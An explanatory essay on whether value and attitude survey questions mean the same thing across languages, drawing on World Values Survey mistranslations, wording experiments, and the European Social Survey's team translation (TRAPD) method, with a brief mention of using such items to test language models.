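# Do value and attitude questions mean the same thing in different languages?

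## What would it mean for a value question to be the same in two languages?

Cross-national surveys ask samples of people in many countries about their values and attitudes and compare the answers. Each question or statement, together with its answer options, is an item. Each item is meant to measure a construct, meaning a value or attitude such as trust or support for democracy that nobody can observe directly. Survey teams usually write a questionnaire in one language, most often English, and translators turn this source version into a target version for every other language. Any comparison between countries assumes that the source and target versions measure the same construct in the same way. Survey researchers call this property equivalence.

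The assumption now matters for artificial intelligence too. Some projects ask people in many countries how AI systems should behave and use the answers in designing those systems. Researchers also ask language models survey questions and compare the models' answers with those of national populations.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people in 120 countries about their social, political, economic and religious values, in seven waves since 1981. Many researchers who test language models take their questions and human benchmarks from it. The European Social Survey (ESS) repeats a questionnaire on social and political attitudes in European countries. Its strict translation rules are built on a team method known as TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting, documentation). *Overview* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), the translation chapter of a set of guidelines for cross-cultural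 surveys, uses the ESS as its model.

### Explaining a gap between two countries

One World Values Survey question asks respondents to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". In the latest wave, 64% of respondents in China chose the first answer, compared with 37% in the United States, according to King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023). At least four explanations, alone or together, could account for the 27-point gap.

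The gap between the two countries may reflect a real difference in opinion, which is what the survey was meant to measure. Perhaps the Chinese public thinks better of other people than the American public does. But the wording may also differ. If the Chinese for "very careful" sounds a little more drastic than the English, fewer people will choose it, and part of the gap will be a translation artifact, a difference caused by the translation rather than by what people think. Respondents may also differ in response style, the way they use the answer options whatever the topic. For example, some agree readily, and some prefer the ends of a scale.

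Finally, the language itself may call up different considerations, even when the translation is correct. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) cites Szalay's example of the word "corruption". *Pup'ae* is the correct Korean translation, and both Americans and Koreans take the word to mean bad and improper conduct. According to Szalay (1981), however, Americans reject corruption as a moral wrong and a crime, while Koreans object to the damage it does to government and social institutions. An American and a Korean could therefore give the same answer to a question about corruption with different objections in mind.

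Differences between the samples are a fifth cause. If one country's sample has more graduates than the other's, and graduates are more trusting, a gap appears that has nothing to do with the question. Researchers handle this separately, for example by recording each respondent's education and adjusting for it. Unlike the other four causes, this one would remain even if the whole world spoke one language.

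Other answers from the same survey may help in interpreting the trust item. WVS respondents also rate how far they trust particular groups, on a four-point scale from "completely" to "not at all". 13% of the Chinese respondents trusted people they meet for the first time completely or somewhat, compared with 40% of the Americans. For people they know personally, the figures were 88% and 90%. China is thus far more trusting than the United States on the trust item but far less trusting on the question about people met for the first time. Sample differences are unlikely to explain the reversal, since the same samples answered both items and any peculiarity in them would have to push the answers in opposite directions.

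One reading is that Chinese respondents picture a narrower circle when they hear "most people", made up largely of people they already know. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) tested this idea in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, using WVS data from 51 countries to relate answers on the "most people" item to answers about specific groups. In 41 of the countries, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, as the item's designers intended. The circle was substantially narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and some countries' trust rankings changed dramatically after the researchers adjusted for it. André van Hoorn disputed the adjustment in 2014, arguing that the radius of trust is a separate construct from its level, and the three researchers defended their approach in a reply, *The Radius of Trust Problem Remains Resolved* (2014). The adjustment also relies on the items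 about specific groups, which were translated too. Even if the circle is narrower in China, that doesn't show whether the cause is the phrase the translators chose or what people there have in mind whatever the phrase.

People in two countries can answer a question differently both because they understand it differently and because their attitudes differ. *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) describes an item on civil disobedience that drew less support in the United States and Canada than in Germany and Spain. When Behr and others asked respondents what the phrase brought to mind, the North Americans mentioned violence more often, so to some extent the two groups were answering different questions. But people in Germany and Spain also trusted their politicians less, which is a real difference in attitude and a plausible reason to approve of disobedience.

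### Construct, method and item bias

Cross-cultural psychologists usually sort the unwanted sources of a gap into construct bias, method bias and item bias, according to where they arise. Van de Vijver set out this scheme in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* (1998), and it goes back to his work with Kwok Leung.

Construct bias arises when the concept being measured differs between groups. The standard example is filial piety, the quality of being a good son or daughter. In Western countries its core is love and respect, while in China it more commonly includes looking after parents who can no longer support themselves. A Western questionnaire would miss part of the Chinese concept, and a Chinese questionnaire would include duties that Western respondents only loosely connect with being a good child. Better translation does not help, because the concepts themselves differ.

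Method bias comes from how researchers carry out a study, and it tends to affect most or all of the items. Van de Vijver and Tanzer imagine a survey on soft drugs that uses face-to-face interviews in France and the Netherlands. Because French law is stricter, young people in France might give an interviewer more guarded answers than they would write on an anonymous form. The resulting gap between the countries would mostly reflect the interview method rather than attitudes. Response styles and the sample differences set aside above are also sources of method bias.

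Item bias is confined to a single question. English anxiety questionnaires often list "butterflies in the stomach" as a symptom, but the same expression in Dutch usually describes falling in love, so Dutch respondents who agree with a literal translation may be happy rather than anxious. Formally, an item is free of bias if people with the same standing on the construct have the same expected answer, whichever group they belong to. That is, E(X | θ, g) must be the same for every g, where X is the answer, θ is the person's standing on the construct and g is the group. Researchers estimate θ from a person's total score on a set of related items. An item that stands alone, like the choice between trusting most people and being careful, has no such total, which is why the extra questions about specific groups were so useful.

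The types of bias differ in how much damage they do. Where there is construct bias, the scores of two countries are not comparable at all. Method and item bias leave the construct intact but can move the averages. Van de Vijver compares the result to measuring temperature in Celsius in one place and in kelvin in another. The degrees are the same size but the zero points lie 273 apart, and for attitudes, unlike temperatures, hardly anyone knows the size of the offset. A researcher could still ask whether the difference between men and women is larger in one country than in the other, since the offset cancels out, but not which country scores higher. Method bias is the more treacherous of the two, because a shift that affects every item alike looks just like a real difference between populations. (Statisticians test for some of these problems under the name of measurement invariance, the condition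 that items relate to their construct in the same way in every group.)

On this account, whether a question is the same in two languages depends on which groups researchers are comparing and how they use the answers. A set of questions on political affiliation might work well for comparing France with Germany but badly for comparing France with China.

### The same question or an adapted one

Survey designers can translate one question for use everywhere, or ask a different question in each place about the same construct. *Questionnaire Design* (Harkness, Bilgen and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of where using the same question works and where it fails. The ESS had no trouble translating an item on whether people consider themselves to belong to a religion. An item about difficulty "walking several blocks" was a problem in countries where neighbourhoods are not laid out in blocks. Close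 translation can go wrong even when everything in the sentence exists in both places. For example, French readers of a close translation of "Does he like adventures?" are likely to think of love affairs.

Asking the same question in every language lets researchers compare countries item by item, but they give up questions that fit each country closely. A question has to be fairly general to be translated into thirty languages, and the University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design)* lists a loss of salience and of fine-grained information among the constraints. The questions may also cover the construct less fully in some populations than in others.

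Adapted questions fit the local population better but are harder to compare across countries. Harkness and colleagues give the example of intelligence, where the most revealing question may be whether a person is quick-witted in one place and whether she knows whom to ask for help in another. Psychologists who thought that Western personality tests missed part of Chinese personality went further and built a new inventory with scales for "face" and "harmony". Researchers can no longer compare scores from such an inventory with those from another country.

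Some methods compromise between the two approaches. Researchers can keep a common core of items and add local ones, then use statistical models to place everyone on a single scale, provided that all the items measure one trait. Van de Vijver gives the hypothetical case of a German inventory of 15 items on political interest, ten of which still apply in a very different political system. If only five did, he warns, the common core might leave out much of what political interest means in either country. Another compromise, decentering, is to write two language versions side by side and remove whatever is peculiar to either culture. This becomes unworkable beyond a handful of languages, and the remaining questions may matter little to anyone. The ESS varies its approach by subject. Most items are the same everywhere, but education has country-specific answer categories, which the survey then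 maps onto a common standard.

For value items, the large survey programmes have mostly chosen to ask the same question in every language. Literal translation is cheap and leaves full comparison possible, though van de Vijver complains that researchers often assume the absence of bias and seldom demonstrate it. Behr and colleagues also argue that if a question has a flaw, it can be better to ask the flawed question in every country than to let individual countries improve it, because an error that is the same everywhere distorts the comparison less. That holds only if the flaw has the same effect everywhere, which is hard to know in advance.

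### Why country and language are hard to separate

In the trust example, nearly everyone in China answered in Chinese and nearly everyone in the United States in English. A full comparison would need four groups: people in China answering in Chinese, people in China answering in English, and the same two groups in the United States. The survey covers only two of the four. Those two groups differ in language, but also in laws, history, schools and interviewers, and no statistical treatment of the two percentages can show how much of the gap each difference explains. Szalay's comparison of *pup'ae* and "corruption" has the same weakness. It compares Koreans with Americans, so it cannot show whether the word or the country accounts for the difference. Matsumoto and van de Vijver, in *Cross-Cultural Research Methods in Psychology*, trace the problem to the fact that researchers cannot randomly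 assign people to cultures, so there are always rival explanations.

One design that gets further is to compare two countries that share a language, such as France and French-speaking Switzerland. The questions then need no translation between the two countries, but their wording can still differ. The University of Manchester's *Countries and Citizens*, a teaching resource, gives a case from an international test of adult literacy. The English version told people to list all the interest rates in a bank leaflet. The Swiss version said the same in French, while the version for France asked only "which rates?". In Switzerland 74% answered correctly, compared with 43% in France. When respondents in France were retested with a corrected version, 75% answered correctly. Some of that gain may come from practice, but the match with the Swiss figure points strongly to the wording. Attitude questions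 have no right answers, so a similar wording error in one could easily be mistaken for a national difference in opinion.

Another design compares two languages within one country, such as Catalan and Spanish in Spain. This keeps the government, the laws and usually the survey organisation the same. Mohler and colleagues advise translating both versions from the English source, rather than translating the Catalan from the Spanish. Language groups within a country can still differ in region, class and politics, so a gap between their answers is not necessarily due to language.

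The closest approach to an experiment uses bilingual respondents. Researchers either give the same people both versions or randomly assign each person to one language. They then look for a language effect, which is a change in the answers when only the language of the question changes. Van de Vijver and Tanzer point out two limits. Bilingual people are often better educated than their compatriots and have had more contact with other cultures, so their results may not hold for the majority. People who answer the same questions twice may also be influenced by their first answers the second time.

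This problem affects the two uses of value questions for AI differently. A project that gathers opinions on AI from people in many countries faces the same missing groups as the WVS. With a language model, researchers can vary the prompt language (the language of the question) while keeping the respondent the same, for example by asking an item in English and then in Chinese. But the Chinese prompt is also a translation, so if the model's answer changes, the reason may be the language or the translator's choice of words.

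## How far can wording alone move a national result?

In 2001, 99% of the World Values Survey's respondents in Vietnam approved of army rule, more than in any other country. In the next round, a few years later, only about a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman looked for the cause in the Vietnamese questionnaire and described what he found in the political science blog *Monkeycage* (2014, now hosted by Good Authority). The English item is about how good or bad it would be to have the army rule, but the Vietnamese version read *vai trò của quân đội*, "the role of the military". People who answered "good" may only have meant that they approved of what the army does.

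### Support for army rule

The same phrase also appeared in the neighbouring items. English-speaking respondents rated "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections", while Vietnamese respondents rated "the role of a leader". Approval fell from 99% in 2001 to 9% in 2006. An item on letting experts make decisions instead of the government had become "the role of experts" in government decision making, and approval fell from 98% to 33%.

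Kurzman relied on an expert on Vietnam for the meaning of the 2001 text, and he could not find the 2006 questionnaire. He therefore inferred that the translation had improved, but he found no other good explanation. Values can shift as younger generations replace older ones, but not by 66 points in a few years.

Other answers from the same 2001 sample support his reading. Dalton and Ong report in *The Vietnamese Public in Transition* that 72% of respondents thought democracy better than any other form of government, and more than 90% had confidence in the army. A public with these views would be likely to praise "the role of the military" but unlikely to want military government. Dalton and Ong also suspected that some Vietnamese did not feel free to express a lack of confidence in any institution. If so, caution may also have raised the 99% figure, although it would not by itself explain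 why the figure later collapsed.

Kurzman then looked at other countries where support for army rule was unusually high. The table gives his English translations of the items and the share of respondents who approved.

| Country | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 2001, "the role of the military": 99% | 2006, wording not found: about a third |
| Albania | 1998, "having military rules": five sixths | 2002, "having a military regime": one eighth |
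| Iran | 2000, "strong government": five sixths | 2007, "military government": about a third |
| Indonesia | 2001, "having clear rules concerning the armed forces": 96% | 2006, the same without "clear": 95% |
| Jordan | 2001, "army rule": 59% | 2007, "army rule": 74% |

In Albania and Iran, support fell steeply once the item named military government. The Indonesian translators made nearly the same mistake as the Albanians, taking "rule" for "rules", but their mistake remained in the next survey and approval stayed nearly unanimous. A steady result over time is therefore not evidence that a translation is sound. A survey that keeps its old translations to protect its trends, as the WVS generally asks its national teams to do, also keeps any mistakes in them.

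In Jordan, by contrast, the Arabic phrase *hukm al-jaysh*, a straightforward translation of "army rule", did not change between the surveys, so a change of wording cannot explain the 15-point rise. Kurzman concluded that Jordan had the best claim to being the country most favourable to military rule. In Pakistan, support for army rule dropped from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001, with a military coup in between. The Pakistani questionnaires did not appear to be online, so it is unclear whether the public changed its mind about the army or the translators changed the question.

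The Vietnamese figure also affected academic work on democracy. Ronald Inglehart, who directed the WVS for more than 25 years, and Christian Welzel argued that a country's political institutions depend more on self-expression values, such as the wish for personal freedom, than on how many people say they favour democracy. They found a weak correlation across countries between institutions and pro-democracy values, which went slightly against their argument, but it existed only because of Vietnam. Their measure of committed democrats counted support for army rule against a respondent, so Vietnam had very few of them and lay far from every other country. One such outlier can tilt the line fitted through all the countries even when the rest show no slope.

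Inglehart and Welzel noticed that Vietnam was an outlier. They suggested in a footnote that its figures should be interpreted differently because the army was a symbol of national liberation, but they kept Vietnam in the analysis. Without the mistranslated case the correlation disappears, which helps their argument. Kurzman made the more general point that correcting bad translations may strengthen published findings as well as overturn them.

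### Prayer or attendance at the mosque

The Vietnamese, Albanian and Indonesian items are plain errors. Anyone who reads both languages can compare the questionnaires and see that the translated question is about something else, without looking at the answers. This comparison can also reveal mistakes that began with the instructions to translators.

In its fifth wave, the WVS asked people how often they attended religious services, apart from weddings and funerals. The English master questionnaire had a note that interviewers in Islamic societies should ask how often the respondent prays. This was probably because Islam does not require women to go to the mosque, so a question about attendance would make devout women look less religious than they are. Answers to both questions went into a single variable in the dataset. Rudnev, in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked what people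 in mostly Muslim countries were actually asked.

Only the questionnaires for Morocco and Malaysia clearly asked about prayer. Those for Indonesia, Mali and Burkina Faso asked about attending services, and the Mali and Burkina Faso versions included the note in the printed text. The Turkish questionnaire asked Muslims how often they went to the mosque, and the Iranian one probably did too. Jordan split the item into separate questions about daily prayers and Friday prayers at the mosque, but Rudnev could not find the answers to either in the general data file. He did not have the original questionnaires for Egypt and Iraq, so he relied on the codebooks, which reported attendance.

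As a result, a Moroccan woman who prays every day at home and never visits a mosque would score at the top of the scale, while a Turkish woman with the same habits would score at the bottom. A comparison of religious practice in the two countries would be seriously misleading, especially about women.

Rudnev read most of these questionnaires through Google Translate and says he speaks none of the languages. Some of the output was garbled. For example, the Turkish item came out as a question about going to the mosque for funerals, which he took to be a software error. His method can distinguish questions about prayer from questions about attendance in most cases, but checking finer details of the wording would require someone who reads each language.

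### Words that translators can defend

Many differences in wording are not mistakes. WVS respondents choose which qualities are important for children to learn at home, and one option is unselfishness. In Peru, 16% chose it in 1996, when the Spanish wording was *pensar en los otros, altruismo* ("thinking of others, altruism"). Five years later the wording was *solidaridad*, and 50% chose it. Kurzman found this case while looking for attitudes that had changed improbably fast.

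Either Spanish version could pass a review. "Altruism" is closer to the dictionary sense of the English, while *solidaridad* is a more everyday word that also suggests standing by other people as well as making sacrifices for them. The questionnaires show that the word changed, but not which version is right or how much of the 34-point rise the new word caused. The respondents were also different people, questioned five years apart.

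The political scientist Jon Mellon examined another WVS item in nine languages, about progress towards a society in which "ideas count more than money". The Polish and Russian translators had used words for "ideals", and the Chinese translators had used *jingshen*, which usually means "spirit". Using large collections of internet text, Mellon showed that these words have different associations from the English "ideas". The item therefore differed between countries, but such texts cannot show whether the answers differed as a result. Kurzman left open the possibility that "ideals" or "spirit" conveys the contrast with money better than a literal translation would.

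### The "sympathy" question in Israel

In spring 2024, Pew Research Center interviewed 1,001 Israeli adults, in Hebrew and Arabic, about which posts on the war with Hamas should be allowed on social media. *Many Israelis say social media content about the Israel-Hamas war should be censored* reports that 59% would not allow posts expressing sympathy for civilians in Gaza, while 30% would. Pew's *Spring 2024 Global Attitudes Survey* (2024) gives the question wording only in English.

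The blogger jefftk (2024), in *Pollsters Should Publish Question Translations*, passed on a guess by an acquaintance, Robert Herr, that the Hebrew version used *simpatia*, which looks like "sympathy" but mainly conveys affection, support or approval. If so, many respondents could have objected to posts that took the Gazans' side but not to posts that regretted their suffering. Around the time of the fieldwork, about 70% of Gazans told a Palestinian polling organisation that Hamas had been right to launch the attack of 7 October 2023, and an Israeli might have taken a post in support of Gazans as an endorsement of that attack.

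This is still a guess about a word nobody outside the project had seen. The blogger, who does not speak Hebrew, asked the AI model Claude about it. Claude first gave "sympathy" or "empathy" as the meaning. After seeing the survey question, it said the word might suggest more active support and proposed *hizdahut im* ("identification with" or "empathy for") instead. This is weak evidence, and "identification with" does not sound obviously milder than support.

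Some readers of the post thought that the wording made little difference. One argued that wanting to ban expressions of support for civilians is hardly less disturbing than wanting to ban compassion for them. That argument is about how to judge the result, and it would hold even if the translation had changed the figure a good deal. Another argument was that half of the respondents would also have banned posts criticising the Israeli government's actions in the war, an item that does not depend on the word "sympathy". Support for censorship was evidently broad, but the other items cannot show how far a Hebrew word for compassion would have lowered the 59%.

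Differences within Israel help only a little. There, 70% of Jews would have banned the posts, compared with 18% of Arabs, but most Jews presumably answered in Hebrew and most Arabs in Arabic, so language and group are again hard to separate. The split between the political right (76%) and the left (25%) is more informative because the two camps overlap more in language. A gap that large suggests a real political disagreement, though the left may include many of the Arab respondents, and right-wing respondents may have been quicker to hear an ambiguous word as support for the enemy.

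In an earlier dispute over a Pew question in Israel, access to the Hebrew allowed critics to point to specific features of the wording. In 2016 Pew reported that 48% of Israeli Jews agreed, and 46% disagreed, that "Arabs should be expelled or transferred from Israel". The Jewish Chronicle's *Do Israeli Jews really want to expel Arabs?* noted that the Hebrew lacked the single letter that would have turned "Arabs" into "the Arabs", and that the word for transfer, *haavara*, was open to different interpretations. The pollster James Zogby wrote in The Jordan Times' *New York Times' attempted whitewash of Israel poll* that the question was quite clear.

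Polls that worded the question differently got different figures. The Forward's *48% of Israeli Jews back expulsion or transfer of Arabs* cites a 2015 poll in which 32% of Israelis agreed that Arab citizens should leave with proper compensation, and another in which 37% of Israeli Jews wanted the government to encourage Arab emigration. Both proposals are milder than expulsion, yet they drew less support. Publishing the Hebrew wording did not settle the argument, but it meant that critics and defenders were discussing the same sentence.

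### An experiment in eleven countries

Surveys that word a question differently usually also differ in year and sample, which makes the effect of wording hard to isolate. An experiment solves this by randomly assigning people within one survey to different wordings. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must then come from the wording.

*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment of this kind across countries. The experiment used a question that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had tested in the United States in 1974. One version asks whether someone who is against all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in the respondent's town, and the other says "allowed the freedom to speak". In 1974, adding "the freedom" raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%.

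Between 2013 and 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 13 probability samples from 11 countries. The effect was about the same size in some countries and not detectable in others. Support rose by 5.8 percentage points in Taiwan, 4.1 in the Netherlands, 3.5 in Canada and 2.8 in the United States. In Germany it rose by 4.3 points in one sample and 8.0 in the other. There was no statistically significant change in France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden or Norway, where the estimates ranged from −0.9 to +1.9 points.

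Silber and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each country values freedom. The effect was larger in countries where more people said in the European Social Survey that they like to be free and not depend on others. It was also larger in countries whose national anthem mentions freedom. The first test covers only eight countries and the second only eleven, and an anthem is a rough guide to what people value. The effect was smaller where more people would have allowed the speech without the extra words, which left less room for an increase. That share ranged from 79% to 94%.

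Differences in translation could also explain the result, since only the German and Swedish versions added exactly "the freedom". The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian versions referred to using one's freedom of expression, and the French version to getting the freedom to speak. But the British and American respondents read the same English words, and the effect appeared only among the Americans. The Dutch and the Danes read similar phrases, yet the effect was 4.1 points in one country and 0.5 in the other. So even a well-translated word can affect answers more in one country than in another. The researchers add that "freedom" might mean individual rights to Americans and independence from neighbouring states to people in Taiwan.

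The order of the countries hardly changed. The correlation between their results under the two wordings was 0.90, which the researchers regard as reassuring. The wording could still change how two countries compared. France and Taiwan were practically level without "freedom", at 79.7% and 79.3%, but Taiwan was more than six points ahead when the word was included. The United Kingdom led the Netherlands by three points under the first wording and trailed it by one under the second.

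Other wording effects are more consistent across countries. Americans are less willing to say that speeches against democracy should be "forbidden" than that they should not be "allowed", though the two mean the same thing. Silber and colleagues cite a 2014 project that found this effect in 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages. An effect this uniform distorts a comparison between countries only if the translations differ. If one translator chooses "forbid" and another "not allow", two publics that agree will appear to disagree.

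### How the known cases came to light

The experiment produced shifts of eight points at most, while the mistranslations in the WVS were associated with shifts of up to 90. Neither range measures the error in a typical survey item. Kurzman chose his countries because support for army rule was exceptionally high or had moved exceptionally fast, and he found the Peruvian case by searching for other improbable shifts. This method will pick up the largest errors, but it can't show much about how common errors are. The experiment is also limited, because the researchers picked a wording already known to affect answers in the United States, and ten of the eleven countries are Western.

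Looking for odd results also misses mistakes that produce plausible ones. In the 2001 Vietnamese questionnaire, the item on democracy had the same fault as the others and asked about "the role of a democratic political system". Approval was above 90% and stayed there in the next survey, so the figures would not have made anyone suspect the item. A translation that moved a country from 45% to 55% would be just as hard to notice.

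Checking items without regard to their results would give a fairer estimate. Glas and Kostenko (2024), in *We have come a long way and we have a long way to go*, did something close to this for Arab countries. They compared 16 WVS surveys with 16 Arab Barometer surveys on trust and gender equality. In 17% of the cases they tested, the conclusion about what predicts an attitude depended entirely on which survey a researcher used. That figure reflects everything that can differ between two surveys, including translation. Neither sample differences nor interviewers inventing answers explained the discrepancies, though reluctance to give unpopular answers may have played some role.

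They also compared the original Arabic questions. In English, the Arab Barometer asks how far people "trust" the police, while the WVS asks how much "confidence" they have in them. The Arabic questionnaires use the same word, *atthiqa*, for both. A researcher who had only the English versions might have blamed a gap between the two surveys on the difference between "trust" and "confidence", even though respondents heard the same Arabic word in both.

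## How do survey programmes translate their questions, and how well does it work?

The most familiar check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One person translates the English into German, for example, and a second person, who has not seen the original, translates the German back into English. The researcher compares the two English texts and looks into any differences. The psychologist Richard Brislin popularised the method in the 1970s. It appeals to researchers because they can use it to check translations into languages they cannot read.

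Back-translation can catch gross mistakes. The Vietnamese item on army rule would probably have come back as "the role of the military". But a literal translation can be misleading and still come back as the original English. The ESS asks how often people "meet socially" with friends, relatives or work colleagues. Dorer (2022), in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, cites the translation scholar Paul Kußmaul, who suggested that a direct German translation might make people think of receptions, balls and speeches. A back-translator would still render that German as "meet socially", and the researcher would see nothing wrong.

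Good translations can also fail a back-translation check. Some ESS countries asked how often people meet friends "on a private basis" or "outside of your work time", which conveys the intended meaning but would not translate back into the original English wording. Translators who expect a back-translation therefore have a reason to stay close to the English even where the result sounds odd. A skilled back-translator can also hide a problem by guessing the intended meaning of an awkward sentence and writing good English for it.

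Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in Translation*, described a more basic difficulty, which is that languages do not match word for word and people work out what a question means partly from its context. Translators therefore need to know which reading the researchers intended, but source questionnaires often left this out. Survey translators who thought aloud as they worked revealed that they filled such gaps with their own decisions. Back-translation, which compares the English source with a translation back into English, does not show which reading a German respondent will choose. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it, although Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, describe it as still popular in psychology and psychiatry.

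### The five steps of TRAPD

Janet Harkness set out the TRAPD method in 2003. In this method, several people who read both languages produce the translation together and discuss the translated text itself, rather than a translation of it back into English.

In the European Values Study (EVS), a repeated survey related to the WVS, Spain's scores on an item about loyalty did not fit the overall pattern of its results. Researchers found that the Spanish word also suggested sexual faithfulness, which the words in other languages did not. To see how the steps work in an invented example with the same difficulty, suppose a Spanish team has to translate "How important is it to you to be a loyal person?", with answers running from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

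In the translation step, at least two translators work independently from English into their mother tongue. The ESS recommends that at least one be a trained professional. Each normally translates the whole questionnaire, but countries that share a language may split it between translators in alternating groups of four or five questions. The translators also note doubts and alternatives. In the example, the professional translator writes *una persona fiel* and uses *muy importante* ("very important") for the top answer because it sounds natural. The other translator, a social scientist, writes *una persona leal* and *extremadamente importante*.

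In the review step, the translators meet with a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design. They go through every new item, including those where the drafts agree, because two translators can make the same poor choice. Dorer's rule of thumb is four or five items an hour, so 30 new items would take most of a working day. In the example, someone reads *una persona fiel* aloud and the team realises it sounds like a question about cheating on a partner. They choose *leal*, but they can't agree on how to translate the top answer.

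The adjudicator makes the final decision when the team cannot. In the ESS this is often the national coordinator, who may also be the reviewer and must understand the subject, the survey's design and both languages. In this example, the adjudicator keeps *extremadamente*. If the top answer in Spain were milder than in other countries, more Spaniards would probably choose it, and loyalty would look more important in Spain than it is.

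In the pretest, a small number of people from the target population answer the questionnaire. Some pretests include cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood a question. Suppose several people ask "loyal to whom?" and a few think of their employer. The Spanish team is not allowed to add "to your friends", because the ESS wants every country to ask the same question, even if it has weaknesses. But it can report the problem to the central translation team. Since the English word is just as vague, the remedy may be a clarifying note for all countries.

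Documentation, the last letter of the acronym, accompanies all the other steps. The ESS gives its teams a form with columns for translations and comments. The Spanish record would contain both drafts, the reason for rejecting *fiel*, the dispute over the top answer and the pretest result. A team preparing the survey years later could then see that *leal* was a deliberate choice, and analysts could look there to explain an odd Spanish result. Behr and Zabal (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, recommend keeping the successive versions of the text, the translators' instructions, and a description of the method and the people involved. They note that published comparative studies often leave out how the researchers translated their questions.

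### What the European Social Survey adds

The ESS looks for translation problems before the English questionnaire is final by having translators produce trial versions, a step called advance translation. For its eleventh round, teams from Switzerland and Italy produced trial versions in Italian, and others made lighter ones in German and Polish. If a phrase is hard to translate, the designers can reword or explain it.

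The explanations are annotations, notes for translators that respondents never see. The note on "meet socially", for example, defines the phrase as meeting by choice rather than for work or out of duty. These notes supply the intended meaning that Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg found missing from many source questionnaires.

Countries that share a language each make their own translation, then compare them and remove unnecessary differences. Dorer gives the example of one country asking "What job do you have?" and another "What is the title of your job?". This comparison is meant to catch discrepancies like the one between the Swiss and French literacy tests. Countries may keep different wordings where usage differs, but they have to record the differences.

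Since its fifth round, the ESS has also had an outside language-quality company, cApStAn, check a selection of translated items against the English and the translators' notes. In another European survey, a cApStAn verifier noticed that the grammar of a question about past partners excluded people with same-sex partners. The company's comments are not binding, but according to the ESS's *Translation Assessment*, national teams have to accept each one or explain why they cannot.

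A team at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona checks the form of the translated questions. In earlier rounds, national teams used a software tool to code the characteristics of selected questions, and the researchers compared the codes with those for the English originals. In the eleventh round, the team began to check error-prone features directly, such as answer cards, interviewer instructions and consistency with earlier rounds. These checks can find a missing answer option, but they won't show that *fiel* makes people think of marriage.

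The choice of languages also matters, because people who cannot answer in their own language may misunderstand a question or drop out of the survey. The European Social Survey (ESS) requires a questionnaire in every language that at least 5% of a country's population speaks as a first language. The WVS sets its threshold at 15%, so a language with 10% first-language speakers would get its own questionnaire in the ESS but not necessarily in the WVS.

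Even with these rules, some national versions of the ESS have departed from the source. Dorer describes a country that turned a question about how safe respondents feel walking alone after dark into one about how safe the neighbourhood is. A confident young man might well give different answers to the two. The question on attendance at religious services asks people to leave out weddings and funerals, and at least one country added christenings. Another country added a long list of examples to the question on household income.

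### Keeping old translations

Most questions in a repeated survey have been translated before, and the survey programmes want to keep those translations because a change of wording can look like a change of opinion, as with the Peruvian item on unselfishness. The ESS tells national teams not to make unnecessary changes. A team that wants to change an old translation must justify the change, preferably with evidence such as a pretest result, and the central teams approve only corrections of real mistakes and updates to words that have become outdated. A German survey, for example, could no longer use *Gastarbeiter* ("guest worker") for immigrants, because the people arriving in Germany had changed.

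The European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* describes a shorter procedure for the study's 2017 wave. Questions repeated from earlier EVS or WVS waves went through review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation but were not translated again. This saved a lot of work, since most of the questions were repeats. It also made the review much less useful, because the reviewer had one familiar text and no other draft to compare it with.

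The WVS's policy of reusing earlier translations, which kept Indonesia's mistake in place, makes a country's results easier to compare over time but harder to compare with other countries' results. An unchanged mistake may do little harm to a study of how Indonesian opinion has changed, as long as people keep understanding the question in the same way, but it can badly distort a ranking of countries. The ESS requires evidence before a translation is changed, which also makes errors with plausible results the hardest to remove.

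Surveys can avoid some of this conflict by giving a random half of the sample the old wording and the other half the new. The difference between the halves shows how much the correction changed the answers, though each version has a smaller sample.

### Does the team method produce better questions?

Dorer describes team translation as better than back-translation and no more expensive. The reasons for preferring it are good, but there is little direct evidence that it works better. A fair test would translate the same questionnaire by both methods, give each version to a random half of a sample, and see which one respondents understood as the designers intended. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes using TRAPD to translate an English sexual health survey into four Asian languages on a modest budget. The method helped uncover errors and nuances, but the project could not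 pay its reviewers and had trouble finding several for each language. The researchers concluded that evidence on how much TRAPD improves a questionnaire remains limited.

There is better evidence for the method's premise that relying on a single translator is risky. For *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists each produced a German version of the same English questionnaire. About 250 people answered each version in web surveys. Average answers differed between versions, sometimes substantially. Among those who translated from scratch, social scientists were more likely than professional translators to produce versions with outlying results.

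Some of this variation is chance. With 250 respondents per version, average answers to two identical questionnaires could easily differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment did not test TRAPD, since each translator worked alone and no team reconciled the drafts. But it links translators' choices to respondents' answers, which most research on translation quality does not do. It also suggests that a country's result depends partly on who translated the questionnaire. A team can reduce that dependence by considering several drafts.

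### Machine translation inside the team

Until recently, guidelines for cross-national surveys discouraged machine translation, but the software has since improved a great deal. In *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach*, Zavala-Rojas, Behr and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine could replace one of the two translators who produce the first drafts. In 2020, teams translated 40 questions from the ESS and the EVS into German and Russian. The questions contained 268 segments of text, such as sentences and answer options.

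Each team consisted of a professional translator and two social scientists, one of whom led the review. In the control teams, the professional and the second social scientist each translated the questions from scratch. In the other teams, this second social scientist instead corrected a machine translation, which translators call post-editing. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation, while light post-editing aims only for an accurate and understandable text. After the review meetings, two coders per language counted the errors without knowing which team had produced which text.

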